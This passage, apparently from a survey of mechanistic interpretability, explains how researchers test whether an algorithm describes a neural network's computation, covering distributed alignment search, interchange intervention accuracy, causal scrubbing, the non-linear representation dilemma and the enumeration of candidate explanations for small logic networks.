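Trained networks often spread one variable over many neurons, and then no grouping of neurons will work. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons are

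h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer holds p and q in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees.

Suppose the researcher assumes that h₁ holds p. The base input is p = 0, q = 1, with hidden activations (−0.34, 0.94). The source input is p = 1, q = 1, with activations (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base value of h₁ with the source value should change the answer to "true", because p is now 1. But the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and answers "false".

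The swap works if the researcher first undoes the tilt. In the rotated coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base turns the base into (1, 1), which is (0.60, 1.28) after rotating back. The total is now 1.88 and the answer is "true".

The untilted version fails on only this one of the 16 combinations of base and source, so its IIA for p is 94%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a swap with no effect would score 75% on this task. IIA has no fixed chance level, so a score is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports what a swap with no effect would score.

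Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds the rotation automatically. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates to give each high-level variable. For each base and source, the high-level model supplies the output the swap should produce. The program rotates both sets of activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to make the desired output more likely, and repeats this over many examples. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed throughout. Formally, a rotation redescribes the network in new variables, and the high-level model must be a constructive abstraction of the redescribed network.

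Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a network they had trained to compare two pairs of objects, the same task as the equality circuit but with arbitrary objects. With 16 neurons per layer and 8 rotated coordinates for each equality check, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons never exceeded 60% in that layer. In the third layer, DAS scored 50%, which is chance. These results are the best of three runs, measured on the examples used to find the rotation, so they may be somewhat inflated.

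Plain DAS requires the researcher to try different numbers of coordinates by hand. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number along with the rotation, which made it practical to study the language model Alpaca. DAS remains in use, for example in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which examines how a Llama model calculates with concepts that repeat in a cycle.

Because DAS searches for a rotation that makes the test succeed, it might find one even in a network without the relevant structure. To check, Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied it to untrained networks that performed the task at chance. The search did not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but IIA began to rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Rotations are a fairly restrictive kind of map, and if any map is allowed, a researcher can match any algorithm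 to any network.

### Causal scrubbing

IIA measures whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, while causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method, measures whether the output stays the same under every swap that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, explain the method with a model that takes three numbers as input. According to the hypothesis, part A of the model checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether either condition holds. Also according to the hypothesis, the third number and another part, C, don't affect the output.

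The experimenter starts with a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output. D should be true on this input, so the experimenter randomly draws another input on which D should also be true, such as (8, 0, 4), and uses that for D instead. On this new input, A should be true and B false. The experimenter therefore takes the first number that A reads from another input on which A should be true, perhaps (4, 1, 9), and the second number that B reads from an input on which B should be false, perhaps (9, 2, 5). Everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis comes from unrelated random inputs, including the activation of C, the third number, and whatever A and B read besides the one number each is supposed to use.

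The model now calculates its answer from a mix of inputs, none of which has to be the reference. If the hypothesis is right, the mix preserves everything that matters, and the answer should still be suitable for (5, 6, 7). The experimenter repeats this many times and compares the average loss with the model's normal loss.

If one activation feeds several later parts of the network, causal scrubbing can replace it with a different value along each path. This mixes more inputs in a single run than swaps on the ordinary network can, so it may reveal failures that IIA misses. The computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

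Researchers may also rewrite the network's calculation before testing a hypothesis, as long as the outputs stay the same. They might split an activation into a part that a simple formula predicts and a leftover error, then claim that only one of the two matters. Such rewrites let researchers state many more hypotheses. But two calculations with the same outputs can have very different structures, and Chan and colleagues count this freedom to rewrite among the biggest theoretical problems with their method.

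### Hypotheses that pass one test and fail another

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Erik compares these methods and describes a hypothesis that causal scrubbing always accepts. The hypothesis has one high-level variable for every part of the network, and each variable stores everything it receives. Under this hypothesis, h₁, h₂ and all the later neurons in the equality network would only pass along the four inputs.

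A hypothesis in which every variable contains the whole input explains nothing, but it gets a perfect score under causal scrubbing. Two inputs are interchangeable only if they give every variable the same value, so the experimenter can replace each input only with itself, and the output never changes. The hypothesis fails under IIA, which compares the network's output with the high-level model's. On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the network outputs 0.01 and the high-level model outputs (0, 0, 1, 0).

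A commenter replied that this is not fundamental to causal scrubbing, since researchers could extend the method to swaps that should change the answer. As published, though, causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to decide which swaps to make. A weaker hypothesis permits fewer swaps and is less likely to fail.

Erik also discusses locally consistent abstractions, a test that works one step at a time. The researcher finds an explicit map for each high-level variable and checks whether its value follows from the values immediately before it. An explanation can do well on this test but badly on IIA. For example, a program might simulate a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, using 64-bit numbers, while the explanation performs the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step matches almost exactly, so the local test finds only a small error. Over a long simulation, the rounding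 errors grow until the two outputs are unrelated, and the explanation fails on IIA.

The better verdict depends on what the explanation is for. The 32-bit program describes the mechanism very well but is useless for predicting where the pendulum will be. Erik doubts that researchers should always demand the strictest test, since it would also require larger explanations, and it is unclear how much a stricter test helps explanations remain accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

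### What perfect IIA leaves open

An exact transformation requires all the high-level variables to agree after an intervention. IIA compares only the outputs, so an explanation can include variables that the network doesn't compute, as long as they don't affect the output. Suppose someone adds a neuron to the equality network that copies x₁ and has no outgoing connections. A researcher might claim that this neuron computes whether both pairs are equal, and that the output doesn't depend on the result. Swapping the neuron's value changes neither the network's output nor the high-level model's, so the claim has an IIA of 100%.

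The claim is still false. The neuron is 1 on (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs are equal, and also on (1, 0, 0, 0), where only the second pair is equal. No map from the neuron's activation could give the right value in both cases, so a test that compared the intermediate variables would expose the error. Erik calls such parts "hallucinated circuits". *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that IIA takes account of the high-level model's variables, rules and graph only through the output. There is less scope for such errors when the high-level model has only one intermediate variable, and Erik notes an earlier result that perfect IIA then implies a valid abstraction.

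Comparing intermediate variables requires an explicit map from activations to the variables' values, and the usual tests don't produce one. As *PLOT* (2026) points out, the alignment used in these tests specifies which activations to change and how. It doesn't directly specify what value a given activation represents.

Even perfect IIA on single-variable swaps can be misleading when a network contains backups. Suppose a network calculates its answer three times and outputs the majority result. Swapping any one copy never changes the output, so someone who tested the copies one at a time could conclude that none of them matters. Swapping two copies together would change the answer. Early interchange tests replaced only one high-level variable at a time, and Erik gives a five-part network where a wrong explanation passes these tests for a similar reason. Newer versions replace several variables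 at once.

A less obvious gap is that a location can pass the swap test for a variable the network hasn't computed yet. In the network that adds three numbers, a location that holds x + y passes the test for x + y. A location that holds x and y separately also passes, because replacing both numbers changes the final sum by the same amount as replacing their total. Comparing the intermediate variables wouldn't help, because the map itself can do the addition. A perfect score, or even a true constructive abstraction, therefore doesn't show that the network has already added x and y.

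Geiger, Wu and colleagues found an example of this in BERT, an early language model, on a task about whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found coordinates that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 100%. The team then searched within those coordinates for a smaller set that held just the first word, and found one with an IIA of 97% to 98%, so the coordinates stored the two words and not their relation. In the network trained to compare objects, the same search scored about 50%, so that network had computed whether the objects were equal and was not just storing them.

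### When an explanation holds for only some inputs

Most hypotheses about trained networks have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) between chance and 100%. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that an IIA of 70% could mean that an explanation is mostly right or that it is completely misleading.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for seven quantities in each of the model's 12 layers: each number separately, the sum of each pair, and the total. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, every explanation that made a substantive claim about the steps of the computation was only partly accurate, although the one using x + y was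 more accurate than those using the other two pairs.

The total had an IIA of 100% in every layer, including early layers where the network had not yet added anything. This is the problem of separate ingredients again, since swapping in all three numbers has the same effect as swapping in their sum. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it requires only that the chosen coordinates contain enough information to determine the answer.

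Their solution is to use different explanations for different inputs. A combined causal model might use one explanation for inputs on which the network adds x and y first, and another for inputs on which it still holds the numbers separately. The remaining inputs, on which the network does something unknown, go to the trivial model. The strength of the combined model is the share of inputs that do not go to the trivial model. If 700 of the 1,000 possible inputs get a real explanation, the strength is 70%. A researcher can always raise IIA by moving difficult inputs to the trivial model, but this lowers the strength, so researchers have to report both numbers together.

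To assign inputs to explanations, the team first tests every pair of inputs under each explanation. A pair scores 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one, and 0 if it works in neither. For each explanation, the program then collects as many inputs as it can while keeping their average pair score above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest of these sets to its explanation, removes those inputs, and repeats with what remains.

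Combining explanations helped considerably on another task, evaluating short logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. At an IIA of 100%, single explanations covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the team lowered the required IIA to 80%, every explanation, single or combined, covered all the inputs. The test did not distinguish between the competing explanations at that level, which is a good reason to be wary of an IIA of 80% reported alone.

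This method risks being circular, because the program chooses the inputs for each explanation by checking where that explanation passes. That is acceptable in these toy tasks because the researchers can test every possible input. For a language model, researchers can't use a list of inputs on which an explanation worked to predict whether it will work on a new input unless someone can describe what the listed inputs have in common.

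*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs into a region where the explanation works and a region where it doesn't. It then examines how the two regions differ to find distinctions or intermediate variables that the explanation lacks.

The flawed hypothesis about the equality network, that h₁ alone holds B₁, shows how this can help. Its overall IIA was 69%, but every swap worked among the 12 inputs whose first pair is (0, 0), (1, 1) or (1, 0). All the failures were swaps between one of those inputs and one of the four that begin with (0, 1). Those four are the only inputs on which h₂ is active, so the pattern of failures points to h₂ as the neuron that the hypothesis left out.

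## Theoretical results: when a match between algorithm and network shows little

A test of structural correspondence is stricter when it allows fewer alignment maps. If researchers allow every possible map, they can match almost any network to almost any algorithm that gives the same answers, so a perfect score is very little evidence that the network works the way the algorithm does. Philosophers met a version of this problem decades ago, when they argued about whether a rock computes.

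### Rocks and automata

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed list of states according to rules. John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar. The philosopher Shagrir points out that a human and a rock would then have the same functional organisation, which matters for theories that explain minds by the computations they perform.

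The argument depends on choosing the mapping after the rock's states are known. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's physical state is always changing slightly, so its states over four minutes, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, are all different. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. Other definitions would match the rock to any other sequence of four states.

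Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a mapping of this kind is not enough for implementation because it covers only what the rock happened to do. If the automaton's rules also lead from C to D, the rock needs a state that counts as C, and it must reliably move to D whenever it is in that state. For automata whose states have several components, Chalmers also required the system to have a separate part for each component, with the parts affecting one another as the rules specify.

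Constructive abstraction requires much the same of a neural network. Chalmers's conditions seem to exclude the rock, but Shagrir discusses the worry that a system meeting them can still implement several different automata at once. This worry is serious for neural networks.

### A proof that almost any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

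- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
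- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The network from the previous section that computes "p and q" is small enough to show how the proof works. It answers "true" if its two hidden activations add up to more than 1.8. A rather strange algorithm for the same task computes a variable V, which is 1 if p equals q, and answers "true" if V and p are both 1. This algorithm is always right, but the network's hidden layer only holds p and q in tilted coordinates and does not compute whether they are equal.

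If V comes from the input (0, 0), where p and q are equal, and everything else comes from (1, 0), then V and p are both 1. The algorithm therefore predicts "true", even though both inputs normally give "false".

No rotation of the hidden layer can make the network do this. The activations on (0, 0) are both zero, so the swap replaces a rotated coordinate of the base with zero. The base activations, 0.94 and 0.34, form a vector of length 1, and setting a coordinate to zero cannot make it longer. The entries of a vector with length at most 1 add up to at most 1.41, which is less than 1.8.

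An unrestricted map can do it easily. The researcher first gives each input a code:

| Input (p, q) | Hidden activations | Code | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −0.34, 0.94 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.94, 0.34 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.60, 1.28 | 4 | 1 |

The map turns each pair of activations into two copies of its code, so (1, 0) becomes 3, 3 and (0, 0) becomes 1, 1. The researcher declares that the first coordinate stands for V, whose value is listed in the table. Copying that coordinate from the source into the base gives 1, 3. No ordinary run produces this pair, so the researcher is free to choose which activations it maps back to. Since the algorithm predicts "true", they choose activations that add up to more than 1.8, such as 1.5 and 0.5.

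There are 12 mixed pairs like this one. The algorithm predicts "true" for three of them and "false" for the other nine, and the researcher picks a different pair of activations for each. Every swap then gives the predicted answer, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. A rival algorithm would also reach 100% with a different set of choices, because the map stores the algorithm's predictions and the network only has to be able to give both answers.

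The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The inputs can be listed, so there are enough real numbers to give every state its own code in every coordinate. Small changes to the activations don't alter a clear answer, so there are always unused activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The spare neuron in each layer keeps a complete code, which lets later layers recover the values of earlier variables.

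With unrestricted maps, testing for structural correspondence therefore adds very little to testing for fidelity. If the network is big enough and loses no information, any algorithm that matches its outputs on ordinary inputs also passes the structural test.

These conditions don't always hold. The hand-built equality network in the previous section loses information, because its first layer has the same activations whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1). An explanation that requires that layer to hold x₁ would fail under any map. But Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely lose no information when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network, with ten random seeds, and never found two with the same activations. The condition about possible answers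 can also fail, since some language models may be unable to output certain words, but this seems to be rare.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

A map that exists in principle could still be impossible to find. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps with distributed alignment search (DAS), but replaced its rotation with a reversible neural network, one whose inputs can be recovered exactly from its outputs. They measured IIA on examples they had not used to learn the maps.

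One experiment used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The task was the name completion described earlier, with sentences such as "Ana and Ben were at the shop, and Ben gave a book to". The high-level model had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues intervened on half the coordinates in the middle layer.

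For models with random weights, IIA was 100% at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models could not do the task, so the theorem does not cover them. Most likely, the map itself learned to compute the right name and to produce activations that made the random later layers output it.

IIA depended heavily on the complexity of the map. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but a reversible network with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training. Reversible networks with one or two layers became sufficient as training went on. Linear maps gave a nearly perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

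Results on small networks were similar. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, where chance is about 50%, the most complex maps achieved an IIA of over 80% in untrained networks with 16 neurons per layer. In trained networks, linear maps again scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, but the non-linear maps achieved nearly perfect IIA in all three layers.

For one algorithm, which requires a layer to hold an exact copy of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. It never exceeded 55% even on the 1.28 million examples used to find the map, but when Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000 examples, IIA on those examples rose above 99%. This suggests that the map described by the theorem exists but was too complicated for their reversible network to learn in full. In practice, limiting the size of the map can still prevent some false matches.

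The most telling experiment used networks with a known structure. The task involved three equality checks, a, b and c, and the answer was "(a and b) or (b and c)". This is logically the same as "b and (a or c)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the intermediate values of the first formula in particular neurons, and another to hold those of the second. They then tested both formulas on both networks. The approximate results, from the layer with the built-in structure, were:

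| Formula built into the network | Maps allowed | IIA of the built-in formula | IIA of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| (a and b) or (b and c) | Non-linear | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| b and (a or c) | Linear | 100% | 65% |
| b and (a or c) | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right formula in both cases, while non-linear maps made the other formula look about as good. The two formulas give the same answer on every input, so comparing outputs would not have distinguished them either.

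### What linear maps buy, and what they assume

These results are a good reason to restrict alignment maps to rotations, as DAS does. A rotation only changes the basis in which the activations are described. It can't store a table of predictions or compare two values, so if the test succeeds, the network probably did more of the computation itself.

The restriction assumes that the network stores each variable along its own directions in the space of activations, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. If the network stores a variable in some other way, a linear search will miss it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it isn't there. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that used a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position. Two symbols in different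 positions could lie along the same line, so no rotation would separate them.

It is unclear how often this happens in large language models. Sutter and colleagues list several findings as evidence against linearity, including days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a helix. But a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can assign to a single variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard say they know of no causal variable that a pretrained language model represents in a truly non-linear way, though researchers who mostly use linear methods would be unlikely to find one.

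Linear maps may miss real structure, complex maps can find structure that isn't there, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, small models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. A powerful probe might learn to compute the property itself, so its accuracy wouldn't show that the network had computed it. Researchers tried controlling for how much a probe could memorise and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never settled on a standard.

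Linear maps can also produce misleading matches. Sutter and colleagues found that their IIA sometimes exceeded the language model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. A linear search can also find directions that affect the output through pathways the network does not normally use, a problem covered in a later section.

### Two circuits related by a recoding

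Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that an unrestricted map can match to it. Such a map gives the researcher control, since it specifies how to change the network's activations to get the effect of any change to the algorithm. But they deny that every implemented algorithm is a good explanation.

Their main example is the pair of equality circuits from the previous section. The first circuit checks each pair of inputs separately, in B₁ and B₂, and then compares the results. In the second, D₁ is the same as B₁ but has no effect on anything, and D₂ is the final answer, which the output copies.

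A one-to-one recoding connects the two circuits, because B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, and D₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal.

But the circuits respond differently to simple interventions. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair is unequal and the last pair is equal, so both circuits output 0. Setting B₁ to 1 in the first circuit changes its output to 1, but setting D₁ to 1 in the second leaves its output at 0. To get the same effect in the second circuit, the experimenter also has to replace the rule for D₂ with one that compares only the last two inputs.

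If D₁ and D₂ were activations in the same layer of a network, a non-linear alignment map could hide this difference. The map would convert (D₁, D₂) = (0, 0) into (B₁, B₂) = (0, 1). The experimenter would set B₁ to 1, and converting back would give (D₁, D₂) = (1, 1). This changes D₂ as well as D₁, and the output would be 1, as the first circuit predicts.

A linear map can't do this. Inserting B₁ from a source with values (1, 0) into a base with values (0, 0) has to raise the output from 0 to 1. Inserting it from (1, 1) into (0, 1) has to lower the output from 1 to 0. A linear swap changes the base by an amount that depends only on the source minus the base, which is (1, 0) in both cases. The change is therefore the same, so it can't raise D₂ in one case and lower it in the other.

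### Does prediction settle which maps to allow?

Geiger, Harding and Icard share the intuition that the second circuit doesn't really work like the first, and they attribute that intuition to what people want from explanations. Researchers see only a sample of a system's behaviour, and they want to predict what it will do on new inputs, after further training, or on a task whose boundaries nobody has fully described. On this view, a map is good if it supports such predictions.

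They illustrate this with a child who correctly compares a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements, the child should also manage a pair of arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. The child only needs to apply the same comparison to new objects. If the child does the task some other way, as in the second circuit, there may be no separate comparison to reuse. Failure on the arrows would be evidence that the original explanation was wrong or applied only to faces.

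By this standard, an explanation with a lower score can be the better one. Suppose a network follows the first circuit on every input but one. A more complicated algorithm that reproduces the exception would match the network perfectly, but the simpler first circuit may still be the better guide to new cases, and it lets researchers describe the exception as an error.

The answer does deal with the map in the proof. That map is a list of predictions for inputs already considered, so it gives no reason to expect anything in particular on other inputs. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. When they found the map using one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still had perfect IIA and the linear map did reasonably well.

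The maps for untrained models generalised to new sentences as long as the names were familiar. An ordinary test on held-out examples is therefore too weak, and researchers need to decide which kinds of new input to test. Changing the names worked well in this case, but nobody has shown that every task has a suitable change.

The networks with built-in formulas are also a problem for this view. The non-linear maps made the wrong formula pass on new examples. Because the two formulas agree on every ordinary input, predictions about the network's normal answers can't distinguish them. Predictions about how the network responds to further training or damage might, but Sutter and colleagues did not test this.

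Geiger, Harding and Icard also understate how easy it is to find false matches. They write that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. This is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for most of the other algorithms.

They do not propose a fixed class of acceptable maps, and they expect the right restrictions to vary with the kind of system and task. Researchers can use prediction to justify preferring some maps and to discover that they chose badly, but not to determine in advance which maps to allow. Sutter and colleagues similarly conclude that researchers should use linear maps when they have reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise have to weigh accuracy against complexity.

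### When two inputs are always equal

Restricting the maps does not remove every false match. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes one that doesn't need a complicated map. In a simple version of the puzzle, a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It copies x₁ into an intermediate variable h, outputs h and ignores x₂. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

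The proposed explanation has one input, u, which it copies into v and then outputs. If u stands for x₁ and v stands for h, the explanation is correct. It also passes if u stands for x₂, because x₂ equals h on both allowed inputs, and setting h to 0 or 1 affects the output exactly as setting v does. Under this second reading, the explanation is wrong because x₂ has no effect on the model's output. On the excluded input (0, 1), it would predict 1, but the model outputs 0.

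One commenter replied that causal explanations always depend on assumptions about the inputs, because for any explanation that holds on a given set of inputs, someone could construct a model that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on a new one. The author agreed, but said the main point was that the explanation gets the mechanism wrong even on the two inputs where all its predictions are right, not that it fails to generalise.

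Another commenter suggested stating explicitly that the explanation applies only when x₁ = x₂. Networks often rely on patterns that hold for typical inputs, and it would be a pity to rule out explanations of typical behaviour. The author replied that this condition would make the predictions correct but would not fix a wrong account of the mechanism.

This point seems right, and the situation is realistic. Suppose a researcher studies how a language model chooses between "is" and "are", using only sentences such as "The key on the cabinet", in which both nouns are singular, and "The keys on the cabinets", in which both are plural. An explanation based on the first noun and one based on the nearest noun will agree on every sentence. Adding "The keys on the cabinet" separates the two explanations. In the abstract puzzle, varying x₂ alone would immediately show that it does nothing. The problem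 is harder when two features always occur together and the researcher can't construct an input that has only one of them.

### Which changes of coordinates keep a concept intact

A researcher who has found the right explanation must still choose coordinates for it. Methods that divide a network's activations into readable features often spread one concept over several features. Two runs of such a method may recover the same groups of features, or blocks, but with different numbers inside them. A method has block identifiability if it recovers each block as a whole but leaves the coordinates inside it undetermined.

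In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied constructive abstractions in which each concept has its own block of coordinates and interventions set whole blocks at a time. They proved that every such abstraction survives any reversible change within a block, any reordering of the coordinates in which the researcher keeps track of where each block went, and any combination of the two. Every other reversible change of coordinates breaks at least one such abstraction.

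Their simplest example of a harmful change has two blocks, each with one coordinate that is 0 or 1. The new first coordinate y₁ is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they are the same, while y₂ is just x₂. No information is lost, because x₁ is 1 exactly when y₁ and y₂ differ. But setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, rather than setting y₁ to a fixed value. The first concept also depends on both new coordinates, so it no longer has a block of its own. The result is still an exact transformation, but it isn't a constructive abstraction. The recoding that connects the two equality circuits has the same effect, since B₂ depends on whether D₁ and D₂ match.

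The theorem concerns changes that are safe for every abstraction, but a particular abstraction can be preserved even under a change that mixes blocks. Suppose the first block contains x₁ and x₂, and its concept is whether they differ. Suppose also that a change flips both values whenever x₃, which is in another block, is 1. This change mixes the two blocks, but it preserves the concept because flipping both values doesn't affect whether they differ.

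This result shifts the dilemma from whether a change is linear to whether it mixes the blocks, once those are known. Cubing every number in a block is non-linear but harmless. The 20-degree tilt in the "p and q" network is linear, but it mixes p with q, which is why swapping a single neuron failed there. However, Zaghw and colleagues assume that the researcher already has the right blocks and a correct abstraction. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments create the blocks, so researchers can't use the theorem to determine whether those blocks are real.

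Zaghw and colleagues also tested whether interventions carry over between separately trained networks. They trained eleven autoencoders, which compress data into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, on artificial data with two known concepts. One served as the reference model, and six of the other ten reconstructed the data too poorly to use. For the remaining four, the team edited a block in the reference model to change one concept, then translated the edit into the other model's coordinates. The results had a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The conditions were favourable, because the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the process that generated the data, and the team used the known concept values to identify each block.

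## Tests on systems whose correct explanation is known

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network, so it is hard to test whether a check accepts good explanations and rejects bad ones. One solution is to study networks so small that a computer can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass. Another is to use systems that people already understand, write a correct explanation and some broken ones for each, and see which checks distinguish the correct one from the broken ones.

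### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed the candidate explanations for small networks trained on logic functions. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested two common ways of looking for an explanation.

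Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it. To imitate this approach, the team listed every possible circuit and ran each one as a separate network, with everything else deleted. 85 circuits made no errors. The team then tried to interpret every neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation was valid if a cutoff could separate the activations that stand for 0 from those that stand for 1, and if each gate's value followed from the gates feeding into it. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

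Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One team wrote two logical formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the formulas' intermediate values. Both formulas reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, and the team found 159 ways to place them in the network.

Neither approach has identifiability, the property that only one explanation passes a given set of checks. The theorem in the previous section relied on extremely complicated maps, but the circuit readings here need only a cutoff on each neuron.

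### How much the explanations disagree

The counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues describe in more detail a second XOR network of the same size, which had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. They list all 24 readings of one of these circuits, and many of them differ only slightly.

One neuron in the first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a cutoff of 0.321, this neuron computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. With a cutoff of −0.003, it computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. Both readings pass. The neuron roughly tracks how many inputs are 1, so any reading with only two values discards some of that information.

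In some of these readings, a neuron in the second layer receives NAND and NOR. In one, it computes "NAND or NOR", and in another, it copies NAND. The two could differ only if NOR were 1 while NAND was 0. That never happens, because NOR is 1 only when both inputs are 0, and NAND is 0 only when both are 1.

The formulas overlap too. For this network, the team tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth, and four of them passed. Two of the four are:

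- "not both" and "at least one"
- not ("both" or "neither")

These two formulas do the same calculation with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate values, and they use the same neurons. The other two formulas form a similar pair. They compute XOR and then combine the result with "at least one", which doesn't change it. So the four formulas contain at most two algorithms, and one is the other plus a redundant step.

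Some real disagreement remains, such as whether that first neuron computes NAND or NOR, and it gets worse as networks grow. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts in this experiment are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

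Changes to training helped only a little. Networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four functions. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with only three neurons each, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. The earlier layers were too big to search, but any working circuit in them could continue into any of the 3,209. The whole network therefore has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209. This result doesn't show that language models have the same problem, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger models should explain why.

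One response is to accept several explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations seems reasonable when they differ only in situations that never arise. It is less satisfying when they disagree about what would happen if someone changed the network, since people often want to know that.

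The other response is to tighten the criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, with causal evidence that anything it leaves out is irrelevant. They consider this more promising than preferring the simplest explanation. It is hard to see why one extra neuron should decide between two entirely different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues also suggest judging explanations by several criteria together.

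### Networks compiled from programs

Listing every candidate explanation shows how many pass, but not which one is right. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) solves this by starting with the explanation, a short program, and compiling it into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to match what transformers can do. The compiler turns operations on a single sequence position into feed-forward layers and operations that move information between positions into attention heads.

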